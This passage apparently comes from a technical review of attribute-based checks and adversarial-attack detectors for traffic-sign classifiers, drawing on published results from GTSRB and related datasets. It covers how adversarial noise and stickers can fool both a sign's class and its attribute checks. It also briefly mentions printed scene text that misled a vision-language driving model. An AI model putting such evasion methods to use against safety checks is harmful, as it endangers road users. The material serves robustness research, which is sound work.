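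It is less clear that the attributes themselves caused this gain. The reference network has far fewer parameters than the attribute models, and Kronenberger and Haselhoff name the additional parameters as a possible cause alongside the additional knowledge. The fully independent model also has extra layers for the attributes, yet its class accuracy is only 0.14 points above the reference, so extra capacity somewhere in the network is not enough to explain the gain. This is only a partial check, because the independent model's class output cannot use the attribute outputs, whereas in M-CDIA they feed into the class. Training a plain network of the same size as M-CDIA without attribute labels would settle the question.

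Costa de Araujo and colleagues compared the same large pretrained network with and without the attribute stage on GTSRB. Over 50 training runs, the plain network averaged 99.06% and the attribute model 97.34%. The attribute model passes only yes-or-no attributes to the classifier, which discards more information than M-CDIA does, so the result doesn't contradict the gain reported in 2020. But it suggests that attributes don't generally improve a classifier that is already strong.

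In all five rows, the attribute accuracy and the rejection rate add up to exactly 100%. Two separate measurements would be unlikely to add up this precisely, to the second decimal place, five times, so both columns probably come from a single count, perhaps of the images on which the attributes supported the predicted class. If so, "attribute accuracy" mostly measures agreement between the two outputs, and the table contains no separate figure for how reliably the network finds an 8. If instead a sign counts as correct only when four attributes are all right, and errors in them are independent, an accuracy of 88% for the whole list would mean about 97% for each attribute. A check that needs several attributes at once can therefore reject many intact signs even when each attribute is fairly reliable.

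### What rejection costs

The percentages allow an estimate of which predictions the rule rejects, assuming the same test images and the same class predictions in both halves of the table. Let a be the class accuracy before rejection, b the accuracy after it and r the share of rejected signs. For 10,000 signs,

errors before rejection = 10,000 · (1 − a)

errors left = 10,000 · (1 − r) · (1 − b).

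For M-CDIA, 196 predictions are wrong before the rule is applied. The rule rejects 1,172 signs and accepts 8,828, of which about 57 (0.65%) are wrong. It therefore catches about 139 errors, but it also rejects about 1,033 correct predictions.

| Model | Errors before | Rejected | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct classes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-DACD | 797 | 1,015 | 374 | 423 | 641 (63% of rejections) |
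| M-IACD | 925 | 1,264 | 517 | 408 | 747 (59%) |
| M-FI | 766 | 1,505 | 608 | 158 | 897 (60%) |
| M-CDDA | 214 | 1,022 | 148 | 66 | 874 (85%) |
| M-CDIA | 196 | 1,172 | 139 | 57 | 1,033 (88%) |

The best classifier thus has the highest share of rejections that discard a correct answer. This is partly because it has few errors to catch, while the attribute part still fails on about one sign in nine. But the rule is far better than chance. It catches 139 of M-CDIA's 196 errors, whereas rejecting 11.72% of predictions at random would catch about 23.

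The rule is worth using if the errors it avoids would do more harm than the rejections it causes. For M-CDIA, it avoids 139 errors but causes 1,172 rejections, so an error must be more than about 8.5 times as harmful as a rejection. For the fully independent model, 2.5 times is enough. A rejection does little harm if the car can fall back on a reliable map. If the car has to brake or call on the driver, a ratio of 8.5 may be hard to justify for some classes of sign.

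An obvious alternative is to reject any prediction whose confidence falls below a threshold, which requires no attributes. Raising the threshold increases rejections and reduces errors. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes how to plot errors against rejections as an error-reject curve, so that a developer can choose an acceptable balance. Kronenberger and Haselhoff's results give one point for each attribute model but no such curve for the reference network, so it is unknown whether a threshold with the same number of rejections would have caught more errors or fewer.

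A detector of altered signs is right to reject a correct classification if the sign is damaged. The rule rejects 1,033 correct classifications, including the 80 sign with the unrecognised 8, assuming it really was an 80. It is very unlikely that all of these signs were damaged, because GTSRB contains only a few signs with graffiti and nobody added damaged ones. Most of the rejected signs were probably intact, and the network missed an attribute or reported one that wasn't there.

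Attribute recognition has since improved. One of Costa de Araujo and colleagues' models got all 43 attributes right on 12,288 of the 12,630 GTSRB test images. It got the class right but at least one attribute wrong on another 57, and got both wrong on the remaining 285. Requiring the attributes to match the class exactly would have rejected those 57 images, less than 0.5% of the correct classifications, compared with 10.5% in M-CDIA. Their network was larger, received images of 224 by 224 pixels and did not have to handle recombined signs, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Even so, attribute checks on intact signs need not produce frequent false rejections.

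### Does a missing 8 disappear from the list?

Kronenberger and Haselhoff did not test the rule separately on damaged signs or adversarial noise, so their figures measure only how well it filters out errors on ordinary and synthetic signs, not how often the attribute output omits an 8 that is no longer legible.

Heidemann and colleagues came closest to running the missing test in 2023. They trained five networks to recognise 43 attributes on GTSRB, then removed single digits from sign images. Removing the 1 barely changed the outputs for "1" and "2", while removing the 2 lowered both, although the results varied widely and some networks seemed to rely on neither digit. A network that behaves like this would still predict the "1" attribute on a 120 sign after someone had painted over the 1, and the attribute check would accept the sign as complete.

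The test shows that a classifier can be highly accurate on intact signs and still fail on damaged ones. It used only one pair of digits and a few edited images, and the training data did not contain recombined signs, so it doesn't show that Kronenberger and Haselhoff's models fail in the same way.

Raman and colleagues found the same behaviour on a larger scale in photographs of birds. They blacked out the part of the bird that an attribute describes and measured the change in the output for that attribute, then repeated the test with unrelated parts. The average change was 0.113 for the relevant part and 0.107 for unrelated parts. In one example, the network still gave the colour of a tail that was no longer visible. According to the researchers, it inferred the colour from the body and head. This is again compensation, but in predicting attributes instead of classes. In photographs of everyday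 objects, hiding the relevant object had only modestly more effect than hiding another one (0.144 compared with 0.095).

The training labels probably encourage such inference. Costa de Araujo and colleagues assigned attributes to whole classes instead of checking every picture, an approach they describe as similar to Kronenberger and Haselhoff's. An 80 sign therefore has the label "8 present" even when a branch hides the 8, and training penalises the network for leaving the 8 out.

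For models that receive the class as an input, the problem is more serious. If every training image of class "80" has the label "8 present", the best possible estimate is

p(z_8 = 1 | y = 80, x) = 1 for every image x.

In M-IACD and M-DACD, the attributes depend on the predicted class, so the attribute part can produce attributes that match the class without using the image. After a wrong prediction of "80", for example, it may report an 8 because the class implies one. The derived figures are consistent with this concern. The rule caught 56% of errors in M-IACD and 47% in M-DACD, compared with 79% in the fully independent model. M-IACD and M-DACD still rejected more than 10% of signs, so they did not simply copy the attributes from the class.

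M-CDIA avoids this shortcut because it predicts the attributes before the class, but its two outputs are still not independent. If the attribute part mistakes a 3 for an 8, that error feeds into the class output, which may change to a matching "80". The rule caught 71% of M-CDIA's errors, a somewhat smaller share than in the fully independent model. Kronenberger and Haselhoff recommend M-CDIA for its accuracy and moderate rejection rate, which is reasonable if the aim is to classify well. For detecting altered signs, a fully independent attribute network might be better if it were accurate enough to avoid most false alarms.

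Better training can make the attribute outputs depend more on what the image contains. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that, under the right conditions, such models learn to base their attributes on the corresponding parts of the image. Heidemann and colleagues got promising first results by training a separate network for each attribute and giving more weight to images that contain only one attribute of a correlated pair. The synthetic signs of 2020 serve the same purpose. For damaged signs, the most direct step would be to cover an 8 in a training image and change the label for that attribute but not the class.

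An adequate test would compare images of the same signs before and after a chosen attribute is hidden, either on the sign itself or by editing the image. It would count how often the predicted class stays the same, how often the hidden attribute disappears from the output, and how often the other attributes remain. The false-alarm rate on intact signs matters just as much. Suppose 2% of signs have lost a necessary attribute and the check rejects all of them, but also rejects 10.5% of intact signs. Only about 16% of the rejected signs would then be damaged. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, that share would rise to 67%.

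To pass the check, an attacker using adversarial noise must produce both a wrong class and attributes that match it. The check may stop noise designed only to change the class, but an attacker who knows the rule can also target the attributes, as later attacks on such systems do.

### What a vehicle could do after a rejection

When a prediction is rejected, the car has no usable class, and what it should do next depends on why the check failed. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where several classes fit the input, from novelty rejection, where the input is unlike the training data. The attribute list is more specific than either category because it can show that a sign is round with a red ring and a 0, and that only the first digit is missing.

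The easiest response is to look at the sign again in later frames. A sign that is 15 pixels wide in one frame will be much larger a second later, and a bus that hid part of it may have moved. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, 2023) showed for traffic signs that combining successive predictions can increase accuracy, and that information from the sequence also improves uncertainty estimates.

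Checking several frames also helps to separate random failures from damage. M-CDIA falsely rejects 10.5% of correct classifications, so if these errors were independent across frames, only about 0.1% of correctly classified signs would be rejected three times in a row. They aren't independent, since a sign in deep shadow stays in shadow, but an 8 that is still missing at close range is probably hard to read on the sign itself. The system should store the attributes from each frame as well as the class, because a run of frames classified as "80" would otherwise look like growing certainty.

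A map can supply the missing value for a speed limit. EU rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021) allow systems that help drivers keep to the limit to use cameras, map data and machine learning, but state that a numerical speed limit sign actually present on the road should take precedence over other information in the vehicle. This makes sense because a sign may be newer than the map, for example at roadworks, and the same might be true of an unreadable sign. The recognised attributes allow a partial check of the map's value. The 80 sign without its 8 still fits six limits, all with two digits. If the map gives 80, the car can use that value with some caution. If the map shows 100, the number of digits does not match, and the map is probably out of date.

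Slowing down is sensible when one of the possible classes requires it. Between "20" and "120", the lower limit is the safer assumption, but only if the car doesn't brake sharply on a motorway. Keser (2023), in *Interpretable Model Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, warns that false detections can cause sudden jerks and rear-end crashes. At M-CDIA's rejection rate, a car that braked after every rejection would brake at more than one sign in nine. Easing off the accelerator while waiting for the next frames would be a milder first step. A stop sign with illegible letters is an exception, because its outline still identifies it and the car should stop.

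The car can also prompt the driver, who may be able to read a sign that the network cannot. The summary of *I do not know! but why?* points out that reject options often work as black boxes, which makes the next decision harder for the person who has to make it. A message such as "Speed limit ahead, first digit unreadable" shows the driver where to look, unlike "sign not recognised". Handing over control of an automated car takes time, so prompting the driver suits a roadwork warning hundreds of metres ahead better than a stop sign at the next corner.

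Finally, the car can report the sign to the road authority or the map supplier. Some of this data sharing already happens. According to Highways News, the map supplier HERE combines data from vehicle cameras with local government sources to keep its speed limit map current. A useful report would contain the location, the predicted class and the missing attribute. One report would be weak evidence, because the 2020 models often rejected signs that were probably intact. If several cars reported the same missing 8 on different days and in different light, a maintenance crew would have good reason to inspect the sign.

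## Logical rules over attributes, and attacks on them

Kronenberger and Haselhoff's rule can only accept or reject a prediction. If stickers make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign while the attribute part still detects an octagon and the word "STOP", the rule rejects the prediction, although the attributes alone would identify the sign. Several later systems use the attributes to correct the class as well. They turn each relation between a class and an attribute into a weighted rule and compute the class that best fits all the outputs together.

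### A stop sign under weighted rules

In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) combine a main classifier with auxiliary models that recognise shapes, colours and contents. They use permissive rules for attributes that are sufficient for a class (for example, a sign with the word "STOP" is a stop sign) and preventative rules for attributes that are necessary (for example, a stop sign must be an octagon). The 2020 reject rule also uses sufficient and necessary attributes, but in the 2021 method a broken rule lowers a class's score instead of leading to a rejection.

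For the question "is this a stop sign?", let s be 1 if the main classifier answers yes and 0 if it answers no. Let p_i be 1 if the pipeline has found sufficient attribute i, and q_j be 1 if it has found necessary attribute j. The score for "stop" is

Δ = b + w(2s − 1) + Σ_i u_i p_i − Σ_j v_j (1 − q_j),

and its probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)). Here b is a baseline, and w, u_i and v_j are the weights. The main classifier adds or subtracts w. A sufficient attribute adds its weight when it is present and nothing when it is absent. A necessary attribute subtracts its weight when it is absent and otherwise adds nothing.

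The table uses invented weights of 0 for the baseline, 2 for the main classifier, 3 for the word as a sufficient attribute and 3 for the octagon as a necessary one.

| Situation | Main classifier | Word "STOP" | Octagon | Δ | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact stop sign | yes | found | found | 5 | 0.99 |
| Stop sign, stickers mislead the main classifier | no | found | found | 1 | 0.73 |
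| Speed limit sign that the main classifier misreads as "stop" | yes | missing | missing | −1 | 0.27 |
| Stop sign with worn lettering | yes | missing | found | 2 | 0.88 |
| Stop sign, stickers mislead the main classifier and hide the word | no | missing | found | −2 | 0.12 |
| Stop sign, noise misleads all three models | no | missing | missing | −5 | 0.01 |

The attributes correct the main classifier in the second and third rows but not in the fifth. The rules treat an octagon as necessary for "stop" but not sufficient, so its presence does not support "stop". No other class in GTSRB is octagonal, so a developer could add the reverse rule, that every octagon is a stop sign. With a weight of 3, this rule would raise Δ from −2 to 1 and restore the right answer. Which errors the pipeline can correct therefore depends on how complete its rules are.

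The worn sign in the fourth row gets the right class with a probability of 0.88, but the final answer does not show that the word is missing. This is the same compensation as before, except that it happens in the rules instead of the network. A system meant to detect altered signs would have to keep the separate outputs and report that the word is missing.

### Gains under noise, stickers and fog

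Gürel and colleagues tested the pipeline on 12 types of German sign from GTSRB, using 3,888 test images scaled to 32 by 32 pixels. They computed the noise with 1,000 steps of PGD. The table shows accuracy in per cent for different limits on how many brightness levels the noise could change a pixel value by. The lower two rows use a main classifier that they trained on noise of up to 32 levels.

| Classifier | No noise | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
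|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, alone | 99.4 | 67.3 | 43.1 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary, with rules | 98.3 | 85.4 | 71.8 | 48.9 | 26.1 |
| Adversarially trained, alone | 74.7 | 70.2 | 65.6 | 56.2 | 29.0 |
| Adversarially trained, with rules | 91.5 | 88.6 | 83.2 | 72.0 | 41.9 |

The rules lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point on clean images and raised it by between 18 and 35 points on attacked ones. They also restored most of the accuracy on clean images that the other classifier had lost through adversarial training.

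The sticker test used American stop signs in place of the German ones, and the attack by Eykholt and colleagues. The ordinary classifier recognised 5% of the attacked stop signs by itself and 87.5% with the rules. A classifier trained on images with small adversarial rectangles reached 90% without the rules and 100% with them. Another, trained with larger rectangles, reached 32.5% without the rules and 100% with them, so most of its correct answers with the rules must have depended on the auxiliary models. All these accuracies are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test used only about 40 images.

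The rules helped unevenly against disturbances that were not optimised to fool the classifier. They raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 57.6% to 72.4% on images with altered contrast, but only from 76.2% to 78.1% in simulated fog. This is probably because fog also obscures the sign's shape and lettering for the auxiliary models, whereas noise computed for the main classifier mostly leaves those models working.

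That also limits what the figures for noise and stickers show. Gürel and colleagues took gradients from the main classifier alone, because some parts of the pipeline have no usable gradient. They attacked the whole pipeline only indirectly, by training a substitute network on its outputs and computing noise for the substitute. This is a weaker test than Athalye and Carlini's attack on pixel deflection.

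The weights are another complication because they depend on an assumed balance between clean and attacked images. Gürel and colleagues set this balance to 0.4 for stickers, 0.8 for noise and 0.2 for weather, but no one can know in advance which of these a car will meet. With the balance fixed at 0.5, the pipeline still did better than the main classifiers across 46 kinds of attack and disturbance.

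Gürel and colleagues also prove that the pipeline's accuracy approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of auxiliary models grows. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the models make errors independently and are as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. Each model must also report its attribute more often on signs of the associated class than on other signs. An attacker who targets the auxiliary models can break these assumptions, in which case adding more models may not help.

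### A guarantee that covers every output

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, addressed this weakness with a mathematical guarantee. Their system again has a main classifier and several attribute classifiers, which they call sensors, but it uses each sensor's confidence instead of a plain yes or no. It combines them in a Markov logic network, a model that gives every combination of true and false statements a probability:

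P(t_1, …, t_L) = exp(Σ_f w_f · f(t_1, …, t_L)) / Z.

Each t is a statement such as "is a stop sign" or "is an octagon". Each f is a rule that equals 1 if the combination satisfies it and 0 if not. Z makes the probabilities sum to one. A sensor with confidence z enters the sum with weight log(z / (1 − z)), so without any other rules its statement would have probability z.

Suppose the main classifier misreads a speed limit sign as a stop sign with confidence 0.90, while the octagon sensor has confidence 0.05. A rule with weight 3 states that stop signs are octagons. The four combinations then have these values before division by Z:

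| Stop sign | Octagon | Value |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 20.1 |
| no | yes | 1.1 |
| yes | no | 9.0 |
| yes | yes | 9.5 |

The last two rows make up 47% of the total, so the probability of "stop" falls from 0.90 to 0.47. But the probability of "octagon" rises from 0.05 to 0.27, because the rule works in both directions and the mistaken class makes its attribute more probable. The sensor's output before inference is therefore the one to use for checking whether an attribute is visible.

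Exact inference takes exponentially longer as the number of linked statements grows. Zhang and colleagues approximate it with a graph network, which passes information along the links between statements and runs in time proportional to the number of links.

The guarantee comes from randomised smoothing. The system classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and outputs the most frequent class. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most frequent classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, no change smaller than

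R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. Because the smoothing is applied to the whole system, the guarantee also holds against an attacker who targets the class and all attributes together.

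On GTSRB, 84.4% of images had a correct and guaranteed answer at a radius of 0.4, compared with 83.3% for the best earlier method. The gain was much larger for photographs of animals, from 36.0% to 61.8% at a radius of 2.0. This may be because rules add less when the classifier is already strong.

A radius of 0.4 is also very small for a road sign. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over the 6,912 values of a 48 by 48 pixel image, each value can change by 1.2 of 255 brightness levels. A sticker that changes even one value by 0.5 exceeds the radius. The guarantee therefore covers faint noise but not dirt, graffiti or stickers.

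### Attributes as the only route to the class

*Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the main classifier with a single network that recognises attributes such as colour, shape and symbol, and a probabilistic circuit that takes the network's output. The circuit is a graph of additions and multiplications that represents how likely each combination of class and attributes is. Developers can learn it from data or build it from rules. Its structure makes inference tractable, because a conditional probability takes two passes through the graph and the time for each pass grows linearly with the graph's size.

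For an image x with attributes a_1 to a_K, the probability of class y is

Pr(y | x) = Σ_a Pr(y | a) · Π_k Pr(a_k | x).

The sum runs over all combinations of attribute values. The formula requires the attributes to contain everything needed to identify the class, and to be independent of one another once the image is known. Chen and colleagues call these assumptions mild and use traffic signs as their example. On four image datasets, their system did better than three other attribute-based models and nearly as well as an ordinary deep network.

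Suppose the lettering of a stop sign has faded. The attribute network gives "octagon" 0.9 and "inverted triangle" 0.1, and it gives the word "STOP" 0.2 and "no symbol" 0.8. An octagon with the word means "stop" and has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. An empty inverted triangle means "yield" and has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The remaining 0.74 belongs to combinations that no sign has, mainly the empty octagon. If the circuit doesn't count these combinations toward any class, "stop" still beats "yield" by more than two to one. But a probability of 0.74 on impossible combinations strongly indicates that something is wrong with the sign, and a monitor could use it if the system reports it along with the winning class.

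The circuit never receives the image, so noise can change the class only by changing the attribute probabilities. Robustness therefore depends on the attribute network, and a better circuit cannot correct a wrong attribute that fits another class. The system also has no second classifier whose output could conflict with the wrong attribute, as with Costa de Araujo and colleagues' roadwork sign.

In other attribute-based models, attribute values can carry information beyond what their names describe, a problem known as concept leakage. A concept bottleneck model commonly passes attribute probabilities, not yes-or-no answers, to the class predictor. Suppose training leads the model to output 0.97 for "red ring" on 80 km/h signs and 0.91 on 30 km/h signs. A person reads both values as "ring present", but the class predictor can learn to distinguish the two limits by whether the value is above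 0.94. The model could then predict "80" correctly without recognising the 8, and an attacker could change the predicted limit by lowering the value from 0.97 to 0.91, without any attribute crossing 0.5.

Training rewards leakage whenever the listed attributes are not enough to identify the class, or the network recognises some of them poorly. Costa de Araujo and colleagues' model passes on only yes-or-no values, which prevents leakage through decimals, but the network can still output an 8 because other features suggest the class "80". Chen and colleagues train both parts of their system together at the end to improve class accuracy, which could reward the same shortcut. They also criticise models that replace attribute probabilities with longer lists of numbers, because a person cannot check what the individual numbers mean.

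### Breaking the rule instead of the class

Developers can also apply rules to an already trained network. Dankworth and colleagues do this with linear probes, the small additional models mentioned earlier. Each probe converts a weighted sum of the values in an inner layer into a number between 0 and 1 for an attribute such as "octagonal". To train the probes, Dankworth and colleagues generated 7,227 signs that, like the synthetic signs of 2020, combine shapes, colours and symbols freely, such as a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

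Their attack adds noise that makes the network's outputs break a rule. Let s be the probability of "stop sign" and o the probe's value for "octagonal". The rule that a stop sign must be octagonal then has the truth value

max(1 − s, o).

For an intact sign with s = 0.98 and o = 0.95, the truth value is 0.95. If noise lowers o to 0.10 and leaves s at 0.97, the truth value drops to 0.10. The network still outputs "stop sign" but no longer detects the octagon. An ordinary attack test would count this as a failed attack, but an attribute check would flag the image.

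Under the reverse rule, a red octagon with the word "STOP" is a stop sign. Its truth value is max(1 − min(o, r, t), s), where r and t are the values for red and for the word. An attacker can violate this rule by keeping the attributes and changing the class. PGD can lower the truth values of both rules just as it raises an ordinary loss.

The table shows the probes' F1 scores for recognising shapes and symbols on the generated signs, and how many GTSRB images the networks misclassified under two kinds of noise. One kind makes the outputs break the rules, and the other, which Dankworth and colleagues included as a control, makes the outputs satisfy them better.

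| Network | Shape probes | Symbol probes | Misclassified, rule-breaking noise | Misclassified, rule-satisfying noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.988 | 0.456 | 68.9% | 86.5% |
| M3 | 0.999 | 0.530 | 76.7% | 91.3% |
| ResNet-8 | 1.000 | 0.448 | 99.4% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 1.000 | 0.653 | 99.9% | 100% |
| ViT | 0.999 | 0.223 | 99.2% | 100% |

A classifier can thus give the correct label when an attribute is missing, but this is uncommon. Rule-breaking noise left the label correct in about 31% of cases for LeNet-5 and in under 1% for the three networks with the lowest rates. These figures are upper limits for the stop sign example because they include every kind of sign and every way of breaking a rule.

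The symbol probes are too weak for the case Kronenberger and Haselhoff began with. The score for the number 30 ranged from 0.165 to 0.440, so a digit missing from the output would usually be weak evidence about the sign. Shapes are much easier to read, but they don't distinguish one speed limit from another.

The last column shows that agreement with the rules does not prove a sign was read correctly. The rule-satisfying noise raised average compliance above that of the original images, yet the networks misclassified most or all of the signs. This may be partly because a rule counts as satisfied when its condition is false. Only eight of the 43 classes have rules, and the 80 km/h sign is not one of them. Noise that erases the probed attributes and changes the predicted class to one of the 35 without rules therefore satisfies every rule. Kronenberger and Haselhoff's check would reject such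 an image because an empty list of attributes supports no class, so the result does not show that these images would pass their check.

Rules can also be wrong. The published list makes a round shape and a white face with a red border necessary and sufficient for "no entry". Every speed limit sign has these two attributes, so a network that correctly recognised a 30 km/h sign would break the rule.

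Compliance also does not show that the network uses the attributes in the rules. Dankworth and colleagues tested this with a deliberately biased version of GTSRB, in which a rectangle of 5 by 5 pixels had a different colour for each class, so a network could learn the colours and ignore the signs. The vision transformer trained on these images scored only 0.132 on the original ones, so it had evidently relied on the rectangle. The probes could still detect "octagonal" in its inner layers with a score of 0.998. The network therefore contained information about the shape but hardly used it to choose the class. A probe measures whether such information is present. To find out whether the prediction depends on an attribute, a developer has to alter the attribute and observe the class.

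Retraining on rule-breaking noise raised the biased transformer's score to 0.939, slightly higher than the 0.926 from ordinary PGD retraining. This suggests that rule attacks can help remove shortcuts, even if rule compliance is a poor measure of whether they are gone.

### One perturbation for class and attributes

An attacker who knows about an attribute check has to produce a wrong class together with its attributes. The noise δ must then minimise

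J(f(x + δ), y*) + λ Σ_k J_k(g_k(x + δ), a_k*),

with no pixel value changing by more than ε. Here f gives the class and g_k the value of attribute k, y* is the class the attacker wants, a_k* are the attributes of that class, and λ sets how much the attributes count. PGD can be applied to this sum directly if every part has a gradient.

To turn an 80 into a 30, the attacker has to change three outputs, so that the class becomes 30, the 3 is detected and the 8 is not. The ring, the white face and the 0 can stay as they are. The earlier linear example gives a rough idea of how much noise this takes. With 6,912 inputs and weights of size 0.05, noise of 0.01 shifted one output by 3.5. For three outputs with unrelated weights, the attacker can change each input in the direction that helps most of them, but each output then moves half as far. Doubling the noise to 0.02, or five brightness levels,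 restores the full shift. Five unrelated outputs require about 2.7 times the original noise, or seven levels. Both amounts are well below the 16 levels common in experiments.

The attack is easier if the outputs share features. A class layer and a set of probes that use the same inner values have related weights, so noise that makes those values resemble a 30 sign shifts the class and digit outputs together. Using separate networks for the attributes, as in Gürel and colleagues' pipeline, makes the attack harder, but not as hard as it would be if the networks' errors were independent, because noise made for one network often works on others.

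The check therefore protects best against confusions between very different signs. Turning a stop sign into a speed limit sign requires a new shape, colour and symbols, while a 120 sign differs from a 20 sign in only one digit.

Systems that give their reasons in sentences face the same problem. *SignReasoner* (Wang, Lin and Zhao, 2026) adapts vision-language models, which take images and produce text, to complex road signs. The model first describes the sign, then lists its parts and properties, including whether it is obscured or blurred. An "obscured" entry would help find altered signs, but the model produces it from the same image as the rest of the answer. Because the description comes first, an error there can also carry over into the list.

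An attacker may not need pixel noise to mislead vision-language models. In the 2026 CHAI study, printed text placed in the scene misled a vision-language driving model with a success rate of 81.8%. Text that changes a model's decision can also change its explanation, so a match between the two is not evidence that either is correct.

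## Detecting altered signs without attributes

An attribute check requires a list of attributes, training labels for them and rules that connect them to the classes. Other methods can detect altered signs without these, using the image regions that influenced a prediction, a redrawn version of the sign, an undamaged photograph of it or several video frames.

### How a heat map becomes a detector

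A class activation map is a heat map that software computes from an inner layer of the network. A convolution layer outputs a stack of feature maps, grids of values that record how strongly each filter responds at each position. Let A_ij^k be the value of feature map k at position (i, j), and let g_ij^k be the gradient of the predicted class's score for that value. In the basic version, called Grad-CAM, the weight w_k of a feature map is the average of its gradients, and the heat map is

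M_ij = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A_ij^k).

Suppose one filter responds to the corners of an octagon and has a weight of 0.5 for "stop", while another responds to foliage and has a weight of −0.1. At a corner where the first filter outputs 4 and the second outputs 0, the heat map shows 2. At a point in a tree where they output 0 and 3, the weighted sum is −0.3, which ReLU turns into 0.

Software enlarges this grid to the size of the image, but enlarging it adds no detail. The network from the 2011 competition ends its feature extraction with three-by-three grids, so a map from that stage would have only nine cells for the whole sign.

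To detect altered signs from a heat map, software has to reduce the map to a number and compare that with a threshold. In *NoiseCAM*, Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to isolate the traces of adversarial noise. They compute one weight w_k for each feature map, using a more elaborate average than Grad-CAM's, and a second weight, ReLU(g_ij^k), for each position. They then build a heat map from the difference between the two weights. They reason that a heat map with one weight per filter contains both the features of the class and the effects of the noise, while one with separate weights for each position contains mainly the features, so subtraction should leave the noise.

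Tan and colleagues report that, for ImageNet photographs, this map is blank if the image is clean or contains only random noise, and shows clusters of bright points if the image contains adversarial noise. Their detector raises an alarm when it counts more than three clusters.

### NoiseCAM on German signs

The method did much worse on road signs. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection*, a January 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested it on 32×32-pixel GTSRB images with a classifier that recognised 90.3% of clean signs. The researchers added FGSM noise with ε between 0.01 and 0.10, or about 3 to 26 of 255 brightness levels. They reduced each map to a single score instead of counting clusters, and used the median score of images with random noise as the threshold.

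According to the results section, the method correctly classified about 53% of attacked and harmless images combined, which is barely better than chance. The abstract incorrectly gives this figure as the share of adversarial inputs identified. The detector caught 45.2% of attacked images at the lowest noise strength and only 32.3% at the highest.

The preprint gives the precision (the share of alarms that were correct) as 52% at the lowest strength and 55% at the highest, but it does not give the false-alarm rate. If the test contained equal numbers of attacked and harmless images, the false-alarm rates were about 42% and 26%. This assumption is probably right, because these rates also reproduce the reported accuracies of 51.8% and 52.9%.

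A different threshold would not have helped much. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how often a random attacked image scores higher than a random harmless one, was between 0.52 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A detector that used only the classifier's confidence reached 0.78 to 0.83. It caught more than 90% of the attacks, although its accuracy of 57% to 67% implies it also flagged more than half of the harmless images.

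NoiseCAM may have failed because successful attacks barely changed the maps. In the examples, the bright areas were still on the digits and were only slightly weaker and more diffuse than those of clean signs. Results also varied between signs. At the highest noise strength, the area under the curve was 0.73 to 0.76 for the 60 km/h, no-passing and heavy-vehicle signs, but near or below 0.35 for 20 km/h, roadworks and keep left. A value below 0.5 means that attacked images usually scored lower than harmless ones, the opposite of what the detection threshold requires.

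The researchers attribute the poor result to low resolution, varying light and a shallow network. They also changed the scoring rule, so the comparison with the ImageNet result does not isolate the effect of the signs.

*PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) detects attacked images by adding random noise to an image and measuring how much its logits and heat map change. On ImageNet, this improved area under the curve by an average of 35% over other detectors that need no attacked images for training. With handwritten digits, the noise changed the outputs of attacked images more than those of clean images, but with more complex photographs the reverse was true. The datasets contain no road signs, so a developer would have to find out which pattern signs follow before using this method.

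### Covering the region behind a prediction

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, developed TaintRadar for crafted patches, which concentrate the attack in a small area. If a patch causes the prediction, covering it should make the predicted class fall sharply in the ranking of classes. But covering the most important part of an intact object can have the same effect, so the system first narrows down the area:

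1. It computes a heat map of the regions that support the predicted class and suppress the others, then covers these regions with a filling pattern such as random noise.
2. It classifies the covered image and selects the K classes whose logits have risen most. These are the classes that the covered regions had suppressed.
3. For each of these classes, it computes a map of the regions that suppress it, and keeps only the area that all K maps share.
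4. It covers this shared area in the original image, classifies the result and raises an alarm if the original class has dropped by more than a set number of places.

In an intact photograph of a cat, the ears may suppress one class and the tail another. The areas that suppress different classes then overlap only slightly, and covering the overlap has little effect. A patch has to suppress many classes from one place, so most of it lies within the overlap.

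Li and colleagues tested TaintRadar against patches that made a classifier label ImageNet photographs as toasters. They used nine classes in the second step and a threshold of two places in the fourth. They report that it caught more than 93% of attacks with about 6% false alarms, although detection fell to around 80% for some patch sizes and positions. For crafted glasses that misled a face recogniser, it caught 73.4% of attacks with 5.5% false alarms. In videos of a banana beside a printed patch, it caught 88.6% of the 598 misclassified frames and raised one false alarm in 600 frames without the patch.

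Whether a 6% false alarm rate is acceptable depends on how common such attacks are. If one sign in 10,000 had a crafted sticker, a detector that caught 93% of those signs and wrongly flagged 6% of the others would raise about 650 false alarms for every sticker it caught.

Li and colleagues did not test road signs, and they expect TaintRadar to fail on scattered stickers in 32 by 32 pixel images. At that size, each sticker covers only a few pixels, a smaller area than one cell of the last convolution layer represents. Higher-resolution images might avoid this problem, but TaintRadar would still need extra computing time, which was about 80 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card.

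### Moving the heat map

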